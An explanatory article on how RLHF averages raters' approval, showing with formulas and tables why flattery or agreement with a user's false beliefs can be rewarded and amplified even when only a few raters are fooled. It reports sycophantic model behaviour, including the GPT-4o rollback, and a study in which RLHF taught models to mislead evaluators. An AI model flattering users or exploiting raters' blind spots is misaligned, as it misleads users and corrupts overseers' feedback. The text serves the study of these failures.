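# Averaged approval and exploits that fool only some raters

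## How raters' approval becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots, on people's judgements of their output. Raters read the model's responses and indicate which ones they prefer, and training makes responses like those more likely. A rater here means anyone whose judgement is used in training, whether a paid annotator or an ordinary user pressing a button. Raters disagree, but training requires a single number for each response, which is usually some kind of average.

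Suppose ten raters compare two replies to the same question. The replies are equally good, except that one opens by praising the person who asked. One rater prefers the reply with the praise, and the other nine have no preference. If they must choose, the nine pick at random, so the flattering reply gets an average of 4.5 votes from them and 5.5 out of 10 in total. The training signal is then a 55 per cent preference for flattery. It would be the same if all ten raters leaned slightly towards flattery, and in both cases training makes the model a little more flattering.

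Praise of this kind is an exploit, meaning a feature of a response that wins approval without making the response better. The rater who fell for it is a susceptible rater, but only for this exploit, since someone who enjoys flattery may still be quick to spot an invented citation. The other nine are neutral raters. Their indifference can appear in the data as a coin flip, a tie, a middling score or no vote. An objecting rater notices the exploit and marks the response down for it. The example has none, but replacing one neutral rater with an objecting rater would bring the expected count back to 5 out of 10.

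### From comparisons to a reward

The training pipeline took its now-familiar form in InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers that GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts raters' judgements and whose score serves as the reward. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

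Raters take no part in that last step. The reward model applies whatever it has learned from them, including a slight preference for flattery, to prompts that no rater has judged.

A survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still presents these stages as the standard pipeline. For mathematics and code, developers can also use programs instead of raters to check answers. Liu and colleagues treat these programs as a complement to human feedback because the programs do not directly capture tone, helpfulness or safety.

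The reward model is typically a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced with an output of one number. To fit it, they need a rule that links rewards to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

The chance that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ depends only on how far the reward of $a$ exceeds the reward of $b$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns that difference into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. The 55 per cent in the flattery example corresponds to a lead of about 0.2. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable, or equivalently, minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all comparisons.

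The formula has no term for the rater. Liu and colleagues point out that it assumes all raters share one preference mechanism, so the odds in a given comparison are the same whoever judges it.

The final step maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(y)] - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities for responses differ, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal case, the exact solution makes the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability times $e^{r(y)/\tau}$. A response that the starting model would almost never write therefore stays rare unless its reward is very high. The penalty limits how far the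 model drifts but doesn't correct the direction of the drift. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can shift a large amount of probability.

Some developers train the language model directly on raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by replacing the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities. This doesn't change how raters are treated, since the formula and the kind of data are the same.

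### Approval from users

Paid raters are instructed to choose between two or more responses, while users give feedback by clicking buttons. *Constraining Participation* (2024) describes how ChatGPT users could give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and, after asking for a second attempt, could say whether it was better, worse or the same. OpenAI combined users' feedback on non-factual replies with labelled comparisons to train reward models for GPT-4.

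A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating applies to a single reply, so the pairwise formula does not fit it directly. Some training methods use unpaired judgements, including Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) lists KTO among the alternatives to standard RLHF.

The bigger difference is that most users give no rating. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that developers using a coding assistant called Cider Chat pressed the thumbs buttons only sparsely. Users do express reactions in other ways. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found explicit feedback in users' own words in as many as 30 per cent of the chats they read from a standard collection. Researchers who simulate thumbs ratings have to account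 for the missing ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), a language model played the user and rated conversations from 1 to 10. Only the top sixteenth then got a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, which left seven eighths without a label. That design assumes that people press a button when they feel strongly, which is plausible.

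Neutral raters who don't vote are missing from the record. If the ten raters in the opening example were users, the flattering reply would get one thumbs-up and nine non-votes. A developer who averaged only the votes cast would see 100 per cent approval. Counting non-votes as zero would give 10 per cent, compared with zero for the plain reply. The flattering reply comes out ahead either way, but when only votes cast are averaged, the nine indifferent users don't lower its score.

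OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of such a signal in use. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several weighted reward signals, and in April 2025 it updated GPT-4o using an additional one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

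The users who tried the update before launch had seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. So the episode is decent evidence that approval data can push a model towards flattery, but weaker evidence about which users' approval had that effect. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including memory and fresher data, and it published no breakdown of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The shift could have come from a susceptible minority or from a mild preference among users in general.

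### Averaging that nobody chose

Ouyang and colleagues list as a limitation of the InstructGPT data that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons." With one label per comparison, no code explicitly averages the raters' labels, but the loss still produces an average.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this with the notion of hidden context: information that affects a judgement but does not reach the reward model. The identity of the rater is one example. Take two responses $a$ and $b$, and let a share $p$ of the raters prefer $a$. The reward model receives the responses without the rater's name, so from its side the same comparison comes out sometimes one way and sometimes the other. With $d = r(a) - r(b)$, the average loss is

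$$-p \log \sigma(d) - (1 - p) \log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $d$ is $\sigma(d) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = p$. The best-fitting reward model therefore reproduces the share of raters who prefer $a$. In the model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, an indifferent rater counts as half a vote for $a$, so the share is 0.55 for the ten raters above.

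This can happen even if no pair of replies is rated twice. Thousands of different pairs might each be judged by a single rater, with flattering replies winning 55 per cent of the comparisons against replies that are otherwise equal in quality. A reward model that generalises will then learn to give flattering replies the same slightly higher score. Because each pair has only one rating, the data contains no recorded disagreements, and someone checking the comparisons one by one would find nothing wrong.

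With more than two responses, the average is a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank responses in exactly this order, assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any response any score. Real reward models meet neither condition, so training pushes their rewards toward this order but may not reach it exactly.

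The derivation implies that a divided vote should produce only a small gap in reward, but practice seems to differ. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), reward models predicted similar gaps for pairs on which raters agreed and pairs on which they disagreed, even after training on every rater's label. The language model may therefore be rewarded as if a 55 per cent preference were stronger than it is.

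Borda counting averages votes and ignores how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined college admissions chatbot. Most of its customers come from well-off families and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users gain slightly, but a few lose a great deal. When raters give scores instead of choices, developers often fit the reward model by least squares, which averages the scores, so nine 3s and one 5 yield 3.2. Both averages are mean labels, which are training targets equal to the average of raters' scores or votes, whether someone computes that average explicitly or the loss implies it.

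Conitzer and colleagues approach the problem from social choice theory, the study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. They call the implicit averaging a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments instead reduce the votes on each comparison to a majority verdict before they fit the reward model. But that requires several votes on the same comparison. When there is only one, the majority verdict is that rater's label, and the loss still averages over raters.

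### How many labels an item carries

Developers can choose how to combine judgements on an item only if they have paid for more than one. The number of judgements per item varies widely among datasets available to researchers. *Diverging Preferences* gives the figures for two sets of chatbot replies, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. *HPSv3* (2025) describes a set of image comparisons, and *MER 2026* (2026), which sets out an emotion-recognition challenge, describes two sets in which raters compare written descriptions of videos.

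| Dataset | What raters judge | Labels per item | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | chatbot replies | 4 | about 10,000 pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | chatbot replies | 3 to 5 | about 12,000 pairs |
| HPDv3 | images | 9 to 19 for most sources; users' own choices for images from Midjourney | 1.17 million pairs after filtering |
| EmoPrefer-Data | descriptions of emotion in videos | several, reduced to a majority vote | 574 samples |
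| EmoPrefer-Data-V2 | descriptions of emotion in videos | 1 | 2,096 samples |

The last two rows show the usual tradeoff between raters per item and number of items, with the single-rater set more than three times as large. This tradeoff limited the data available for *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), whose method requires the fraction of raters who preferred each response. In one of its four datasets, most comparisons had a single label, so the researchers could keep only the small subset with two or more.

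Even when a comparison has several labels, training does not always use them all. MultiPref draws on 227 raters, and each comparison has two labels from experts and two from crowdworkers. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025) used one of the four, picked at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". They also dropped ties, which made up 26 per cent of the labels. Dropping ties has the same effect as users' silence. If the nine neutral raters in the opening example mark a tie and the developer discards ties, the only label left favours flattery. Counting each tie as half a vote, the convention that Halpern and colleagues give for the Borda count, keeps the figure at 55 per cent.

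Other teams do the opposite and keep only data on which raters largely agree. The HPDv3 team trained only on pairs for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. The organisers of the emotion challenge showed each of 1,000 test samples to three raters and kept the 380 on which the raters reached consensus. A pair on which raters split 55 to 45 would rarely pass either filter.

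### Four ways to combine the judgements

There are four competing proposals for turning raters' labels into a reward. The first is to keep the mean label. The second is to use the majority label, the verdict of more than half of an item's raters, or the median where raters give scores. The third is to give each rater a reliability weight, based on credentials or measured accuracy, that sets how much their label counts. The fourth is to lower the reward, as a precaution, for responses on which raters disagree.

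Researchers have questioned averaging raters' approval since the training pipeline was first developed. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning a model to the average rater may be undesirable where raters disagree, and suggested giving more weight to members of a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. This weight is based on the group's stake in the outcome, while a reliability weight is based on raters' accuracy, so the two methods can favor different people.

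The choice also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact, or hold a share of authority as representatives of the public. If raters extend the designers' judgement, the one who fell for the praise has made a mistake, and the designers may overrule it. If raters supply evidence, the designers should ask how reliable this rater is. If raters hold authority, their approval counts because of who they are, and discounting one of them as gullible is much harder to justify.

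## Why an average pays for fooling a few raters

Suppose a share $s$ of the raters is susceptible to an exploit, a share $o$ objects to it, and the rest are neutral. Whether the exploit raises the reward depends on how raters record their judgements and how the developer treats neutral judgements.

### The break-even point

When raters give scores, the exploit changes the mean label by

$$s\,g - o\,l$$

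where $g$ is the number of points a susceptible rater adds and $l$ is the number an objecting rater takes off. Neutral raters change nothing.

The ends of the scale limit how far an exploit can raise or lower a rater's score. On a five-point scale, a reply that already earns a 4 can gain only one point but lose three, so one harsh objector offsets three susceptible raters. For a reply that earns a 2, it takes three objectors to offset one susceptible rater. Averaging therefore discourages exploits more in good replies than in poor ones.

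Pairwise votes work differently. When two replies differ only in the exploit, susceptible raters pick the reply that has it, objecting raters pick the other, and neutral raters flip a coin. The exploit then wins with probability

$$P = s + \frac{1 - s - o}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - o}{2}$$

An exploit wins more than half the time whenever the share of raters it fools, $s$, exceeds the share who object to it, $o$, however small both are. Each objecting rater cancels exactly one fooled rater, no matter how strongly either feels. An exploit that fools 2 per cent of raters and annoys 1 per cent therefore still wins more often than it loses. It can leave most raters unpersuaded, as long as they don't notice it.

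The exploit can raise average approval even when it makes the reply worse. Suppose that nobody minds the praise itself, but it takes up space that useful content would have filled. The raters who aren't susceptible now choose the flattering reply with probability $q$, a little under one half. Raters overall choose the two replies equally often when $s + (1 - s)q = 1/2$, and with $s$ at 10 per cent that gives a $q$ of about 44 per cent. Training therefore favours the exploit even if the other nine raters in ten prefer the plain reply by a margin of almost 56 to 44. Averaging does its clearest harm in this case, because most people end up with replies they like less.

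### From a small lead to a common habit

A 55 per cent win rate looks harmless, but the last stage of training enlarges its effect. With $s$ at 10 per cent and $o$ at zero, the best-fitting reward model gives the exploit a lead of $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of using the exploit by

$$e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$$

where the gap is the lead in reward and $\beta$, the optimisation strength, is 1 divided by the penalty weight $\tau$. A model that starts by using the exploit in 1 per cent of its replies has odds of 1 to 99. At strength 10, training multiplies those odds by about 7.4, which brings the exploit to 7 per cent of replies. At strength 20 the multiplier is about 55, and the share reaches 36 per cent.

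The table repeats the calculation for other mixes of raters, always starting from 1 per cent of replies.

| Susceptible | Objecting | Exploit wins | Reward gap | Share at strength 10 | Share at strength 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 55% | 0.20 | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 5% | 52.5% | 0.10 | 2.7% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 15% | 47.5% | −0.10 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 51% | 0.04 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
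| 2% | 1% | 50.5% | 0.02 | 1.2% | 1.5% |

A few objecting raters can greatly reduce an exploit's share. If 5 per cent of raters object, the share at strength 20 falls from 36 to 7 per cent. An exploit that fools only 2 per cent of raters spreads slowly, but would still reach about 36 per cent at strength 100. If $s$ is the share of raters fooled and $o$ the share who object, the gap is roughly $2(s - o)$ for small margins, so five times the strength makes up for a margin one fifth the size.

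These figures assume that neutral raters' coin flips stay in the data. If neutral raters mark ties and the developer discards them, the exploit wins with probability $s/(s + o)$ and the gap becomes $\ln(s/o)$. With 2 per cent susceptible and 1 per cent objecting, the win rate rises from 50.5 to 67 per cent and the gap from 0.02 to 0.69. At strength 10, the exploit would go from 1 per cent of replies to about 91 per cent. Discarding ties looks like routine cleaning and can affect the exploit's share of replies far more than the number of susceptible raters does.

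Optimisation at these strengths rewards real quality much more than it rewards the exploit. A reply that 73 per cent of raters prefer has a reward lead of 1, and at strength 10 its odds grow about 22,000-fold. But this doesn't remove the exploit, because a model can add praise to a good reply as easily as to a poor one.

Adding more raters doesn't dilute the effect of gullible ones if their share of the labels stays the same. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* for a related case, in which stressful working conditions shift raters' judgement. If a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from affected raters, and each of those labels is more likely by $\delta$ to favour a certain kind of reply, the overall preference moves by $f\delta$. In one of their examples, 20 per cent of labels shift by 15 percentage points, which moves the preference from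 50 to 53 per cent and opens a reward gap of about 0.12. A fully susceptible rater goes from choosing a reply half the time to always choosing it, so $\delta$ is one half, and the effect would be the same if such raters gave only 6 per cent of the labels.

Collecting more labels reduces chance error but does not remove the bias towards replies that fool some raters. When replies are otherwise equal, a win rate of 55 per cent is two standard errors from an even split after about 400 comparisons, while 51 per cent needs about 10,000. In a small dataset, chance can hide or reverse the effect of an exploit that fools 2 per cent of raters, but a reward model can learn the effect reliably from a large one.

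Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who share a vendor and working conditions may be biased in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.1 inside groups of 200, 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the bias harder to measure but no smaller. They use illustrative numbers because nobody has measured this correlation among raters who compare chatbot replies, and they claim no direct evidence that stress has altered a real preference dataset.

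### Rankings of many replies

Real datasets contain many kinds of reply, so the two-reply formula needs extending. The Borda count theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues provides the means. Let $p(a, b)$ be the share of raters who prefer reply $a$ to reply $b$, with each indifferent rater counted as one half, and let $BC(a)$ be the average of $p(a, b)$ over all the alternatives. In these symbols, the fitted reward $\hat{u}$ satisfies

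$$\hat{u}(a) > \hat{u}(b) \iff BC(a) > BC(b)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible reward model, and an equal chance of comparing any pair of replies. It also allows a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists even if one reply wins every comparison.

The proof looks at the point where the loss stops falling. Leaving the small penalty aside, every reply $a$ then satisfies

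$$\sum_c \sigma\big(\hat{u}(a) - \hat{u}(c)\big) = \sum_c p(a, c)$$

where the sums run over all replies and a reply's comparison with itself counts as half a win. The right-hand side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of replies. The left-hand side is the number of wins that the fitted rewards predict, which grows with $\hat{u}(a)$. A reply with more wins therefore needs a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Zermelo. In ideal training, they add, the ratio of a reply's new probability to its old one follows the same order.

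Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a reply's Borda count equals its average percentile position in the raters' own rankings, and this makes it possible to work out what an exploit is worth. Neutral raters put the reply in the same place with or without it. If susceptible raters move the reply up by a fraction $k$ of their ranking and objecting raters move it down by a fraction $m$, the Borda count changes by

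$$s\,k - o\,m$$

This has the same form as the formula for scores, with ranks in place of points. Suppose 10 per cent of raters move a flattering reply from the middle of their ranking to the top, and another 10 per cent move it down by a tenth of the ranking. The first group adds 0.05 to the count and the second subtracts 0.01, so the exploit raises the count even though the groups are the same size. If the second group put the reply at the very bottom instead, the two effects would cancel. Mild disapproval is therefore a weak defence against an exploit that strongly appeals to the raters it fools.

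According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours a compromise that no group of raters strongly objects to. That is attractive when people disagree about values. But an exploit that most raters overlook can also avoid strong objections, because those raters haven't noticed it. Half a vote is a reasonable way to record the indifference of a rater who considered the praise and thought it harmless, but a rater who never noticed the praise also contributes half a vote.

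A reward model that scores every reply with one set of parameters can depart seriously from this order. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model built as a linear function of fixed features can rank two replies in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better. Fitting the model could erase a lead as small as 0.04.

### When training amplifies agreement

Agreeing with the user is the exploit with the most evidence. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of raters' choices. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a finding that optimising Anthropic's Claude 2 harder against a preference model increased some sycophantic features.

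Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when the first finding leads to the second. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief that the prompt conveys. Let $A$ be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects the user, and let $p$ be the share of agreeing replies before training. After ideal training at strength $\beta$, the share $p_\beta$ satisfies

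$$p_\beta - p = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]} = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

The covariance and the averages are computed over the starting model's replies. Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ among agreeing replies, and $m_0$ is the average among correcting replies. Sycophancy grows exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing replies are over-represented among those with high rewards.

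The same formula applies to the flattery example. With $p$ at 0.01, $m_1$ at 7.4 and $m_0$ at 1, the share rises by six percentage points, from 1 to 7 per cent. A model that assigns high probability to the correct facts is safer because it almost never agrees with a false belief, so $p(1-p)$ is small and training has little to amplify.

When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards, and sycophancy grows if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace that difference to raters through what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic:

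$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random agreeing reply and $y_0$ is a random correcting one. Only mixed pairs matter, because comparing two agreeing replies doesn't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, $B$ equals the difference in average reward. If 10 per cent of raters are susceptible to every agreeing reply and nobody objects, $B$ is again 0.20.

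When the formula fits imperfectly, $B$ has to be large enough to outweigh the error. Suppose that all the true and fitted probabilities lie between 10 and 90 per cent, and that the fitted ones are off by one percentage point on average. The theorem guarantees a reward for agreement only if $B$ exceeds about 0.11. An exploit that fools 10 per cent of raters has a large enough $B$, but one that fools 2 per cent has a $B$ of only 0.04. In the second case there may still be a reward for agreement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

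A high win rate isn't enough either. Shapira and colleagues construct cases in which raters usually prefer agreement but agreeing replies still earn less reward on average. Suppose 95 per cent of agreeing replies win 60 per cent of their mixed comparisons, and the other 5 per cent are so crude that they win once in 10,000. Agreement wins 57 per cent of the time overall, yet $B$ is about −0.08 because the crude replies lose so heavily. Very weak optimisation would make the model slightly less sycophantic, but at strength 1, $m_1$ is about 1.4 times $m_0$, so agreement grows. Training suppresses the crude replies and makes the rest more common, so raters who object to blatant flattery give little protection against the subtle kind.

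Strong optimisation can also favour correction over agreement. If a few correcting replies are outstanding, they may have enough reward to outweigh all the agreeing ones. This helps against agreement with a false belief, since a reply can't both endorse the belief and correct it. It helps less against praise, which an outstanding reply can also include.

The analysis also covers best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny lead can have the same effect as a large one. If replies differed only in whether they used the exploit, and 1 per cent did, best-of-64 would select an exploiting reply about 47 per cent of the time, whether the exploit fooled 10 per cent of raters or 2 per cent. In practice replies also differ in quality, so a tiny lead decides the outcome only among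 replies that would otherwise score about the same.

### Testing the prediction

To find out how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from an existing sycophancy test. In each prompt, the user either hesitantly suggested something, such as a wrong answer, or challenged the model's first answer, ending with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

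Agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The share was slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges and similar for small and large reward models. Correcting replies had the higher average reward on the other prompts, so these reward models had also learned a good deal about accuracy.

The researchers next divided the prompts by which kind of reply the reward favoured and applied best-of-$N$ to a different language model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction. A version of that model trained by reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it. The best-of-$N$ result was partly inevitable, since the method selects whatever the reward model scores highest. It is still informative because a gap measured on some models' replies predicted how sycophancy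 would change in another's.

The 30 to 40 per cent figure is less reliable. The two instructions changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, and reward models may give higher scores to an encouraging style. The researchers didn't control for how long or how emotional the replies were. They also point out that deployed systems often use much larger, private reward models.

The same theory gives a correction, in which the developer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. The smallest amount that prevents sycophancy from growing is $\frac{1}{\beta}\ln(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In the flattery example this is 0.20, which equals the lead that the susceptible raters created. The developer doesn't need to identify those raters, but does need a reliable detector for the exploit. The correction can't help with exploits the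 developer hasn't thought of, and the model may learn to get around a flawed detector.

### A minority or a general lean

Shapira and colleagues describe a bias in the rater population as a whole, which could equally come from a susceptible minority or a mild lean across all raters. The experiment therefore supports the claim that biased approval gets amplified, but it doesn't show that a susceptible minority caused the bias. Halpern and colleagues discuss a similar ambiguity. With one comparison from each rater, raters who are all indifferent look the same as raters split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Under mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to tell these cases apart.

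Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations of why raters reward agreement. Raters may find it supportive or polite even when they don't share the user's belief, which would suggest that raters in general lean toward agreement. Or they may favour replies that match their own beliefs, in which case each misconception would fool only a minority of raters, those who already hold it. Based on the second explanation, the researchers conjecture, but haven't tested, that sycophancy is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, as chatbot users do.

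Some exploits clearly work on more than a few people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) checked whether its results came from a few especially susceptible evaluators. Depending on the task and the reward, 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators made more errors when judging the model's output after RLHF than before it.

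## What majority votes and median ratings change

An exploit raises the mean label whenever it fools at least one rater and none object. Under majority rule, the label goes to whichever reply more than half of an item's raters prefer, so a susceptible minority can't decide it alone. Developers also don't need to identify the gullible raters, because every vote counts the same. But the minority can still win if enough neutral raters, voting at random, happen to side with it.

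### The median of ten scores

Suppose ten raters would each give a plain reply 5 points out of 10. A flattering version fools one of them, who gives it 10, while the other nine still give it 5. The mean rises to 5.5. The median of ten scores is the average of the middle two when the scores are put in order, so it stays at 5. It would still be 5 if four raters were fooled, but would rise to 7.5 with five and 10 with six.

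Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to bad scores by its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad scores that can push it arbitrarily far off. The median's breakdown point is 50 per cent, while the mean's is zero because one extreme enough score can move it any distance. A rating scale limits how extreme a score can be, and on a scale from 1 to 10 one rater in ten can shift the mean by at most 0.9 points. But training amplifies small advantages in score, so a shift well within that limit can still make flattery common.

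The exploit shifts the median much less than the mean as long as neutral raters all give the same score. If 10 per cent of raters are susceptible, the median of a five-person panel jumps to 10 only when at least three members are susceptible, which happens in 0.9 per cent of panels. Median labels average 5.04, compared with 5.5 for mean labels.

Real neutral raters give a range of scores, so the median moves too. If a tenth of a large group is fooled into giving top scores, the new median is the score below which 55.6 per cent of the neutral ratings fall (0.5 divided by 0.9). If the neutral ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the median rises by 0.14 points. The rise is the same whether the fooled raters give 8 or 10, so fooling them still raises the median, but pleasing them more doesn't raise it further.

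### Three ways to count indifference

Pairwise votes are harder to protect, because a forced choice turns indifference into a vote for one side. Suppose five raters compare two replies that differ only in the exploit. Each rater has a 10 per cent chance of being susceptible, and the rest are neutral. If neutral raters flip coins, each vote goes to the exploit with probability 0.55, and the exploit wins a majority with probability

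$$\sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j}\, 0.55^{\,j}\; 0.45^{\,5-j} \approx 0.593$$

Five raters voting by majority choose the exploit more often than a single rater does. If one rater is fooled and the other four are guessing, the exploit wins whenever at least two of those four pick it.

The exploit is far less likely to win if neutral raters can decline to choose and the developer requires three votes out of five, because it must then fool at least three raters. The same sum with 0.10 and 0.90 in place of 0.55 and 0.45 gives a probability of 0.0086, or under 1 per cent.

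If neutral raters instead abstain and the majority of votes cast decides, the exploit wins whenever the panel contains at least one susceptible rater, because nobody votes the other way. The probability that a panel contains at least one is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41 per cent.

The last column of the table shows how each rule affects training. As in the earlier examples, the model initially uses the exploit in 1 per cent of its replies and trains at strength 10. Items without a verdict stay in the data as ties.

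| Rule | Exploit wins | Plain reply wins | No verdict | Exploit's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, coin flips | 55% | 45% | 0% | 7% |
| Five raters, coin flips, majority | 59% | 41% | 0% | 30% |
| Five raters, three votes required | 0.9% | 0% | 99.1% | 1.2% |
| Five raters, majority of votes cast | 41% | 0% | 59% | 98% |

Larger panels widen the differences between the voting rules. With 25 raters, the exploit wins 69 per cent of items if raters with no preference flip a coin, and 93 per cent if they abstain and the majority of votes cast decides. If they abstain but the exploit still needs 13 votes, it wins about one item in six million.

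The strict rule protects training only if the developer keeps the undecided items. The plain reply never wins under that rule, because neutral raters don't vote for it. Discarding undecided items would therefore leave only labels that favour the exploit, as discarding ties would.

Panels with an even number of raters, such as MultiPref's panels of four, can also tie. If each of four raters had the same 55 per cent chance of preferring the exploit, it would win 39 per cent of pairs, the plain reply would win 24 per cent, and the other 37 per cent would be ties. Dropping the ties would give the exploit 62 per cent of the remaining pairs, slightly more than it gets from a panel of five.

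Keeping only unanimous items makes matters worse. If five raters each favour the exploit 55 per cent of the time, they all agree on about 7 per cent of items, and they favour the exploit in 73 per cent of those. The retained data would look very reliable because every item has five matching votes.

### Why a small bloc beats an indifferent crowd

The rise from 55 to 59 per cent is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet considered voters who choose independently between two options, each with the same chance of choosing correctly. If that chance is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter's chance is below one half, a majority is more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

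Condorcet's jury theorem is a classic argument for majority rule, but the same mathematics applies when an exploit fools some raters. In a large panel, the neutral raters' guesses tend to cancel out, while the fooled raters all vote for the exploit. With 101 raters, 10 per cent of them susceptible on average, the majority would choose the exploit on 84 per cent of items.

With an odd number of raters, the exploit wins most majority verdicts exactly when it wins most single votes. Majority voting therefore doesn't move the break-even point, but it widens the lead of whichever reply is ahead. Suppose the exploit makes a reply worse, so that raters who aren't susceptible choose it only 40 per cent of the time, and it wins 46 per cent of single votes overall. It would win only 43 per cent of five-rater majorities, so the panel helps. Near an even split, a panel of five multiplies the lead by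 about 1.9 and a panel of 25 by about 4. An exploit that fools 2 per cent of raters and wins 51 per cent of single votes would win about 54 per cent of verdicts from panels of 25.

Lionel Penrose studied the same effect from the minority's side in 1946. He considered a resolute bloc, whose members always vote together, among indifferent voters who choose at random. With $n$ indifferent voters, the margin among them is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ votes, so a bloc of that size gets its way about 84 per cent of the time. Reaching that rate takes 100 resolute voters among 10,000 indifferent ones, or 1,000 among a million, so the bloc needs a smaller share of a larger crowd. *Penrose and the Indifferent Crowd* (Uzunova, 2021) argues that Penrose had much more than voting in mind, including acute social issues of the Cold War.

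Penrose's calculation assumes that voters are independent and unbiased, and *On Influence and Compromise* cautions that both assumptions may be far from the truth in specific cases. Neutral raters may slightly dislike the exploit without knowing why. If their support for it falls below the 44 per cent worked out earlier, a bloc of 10 per cent loses more often than it wins.

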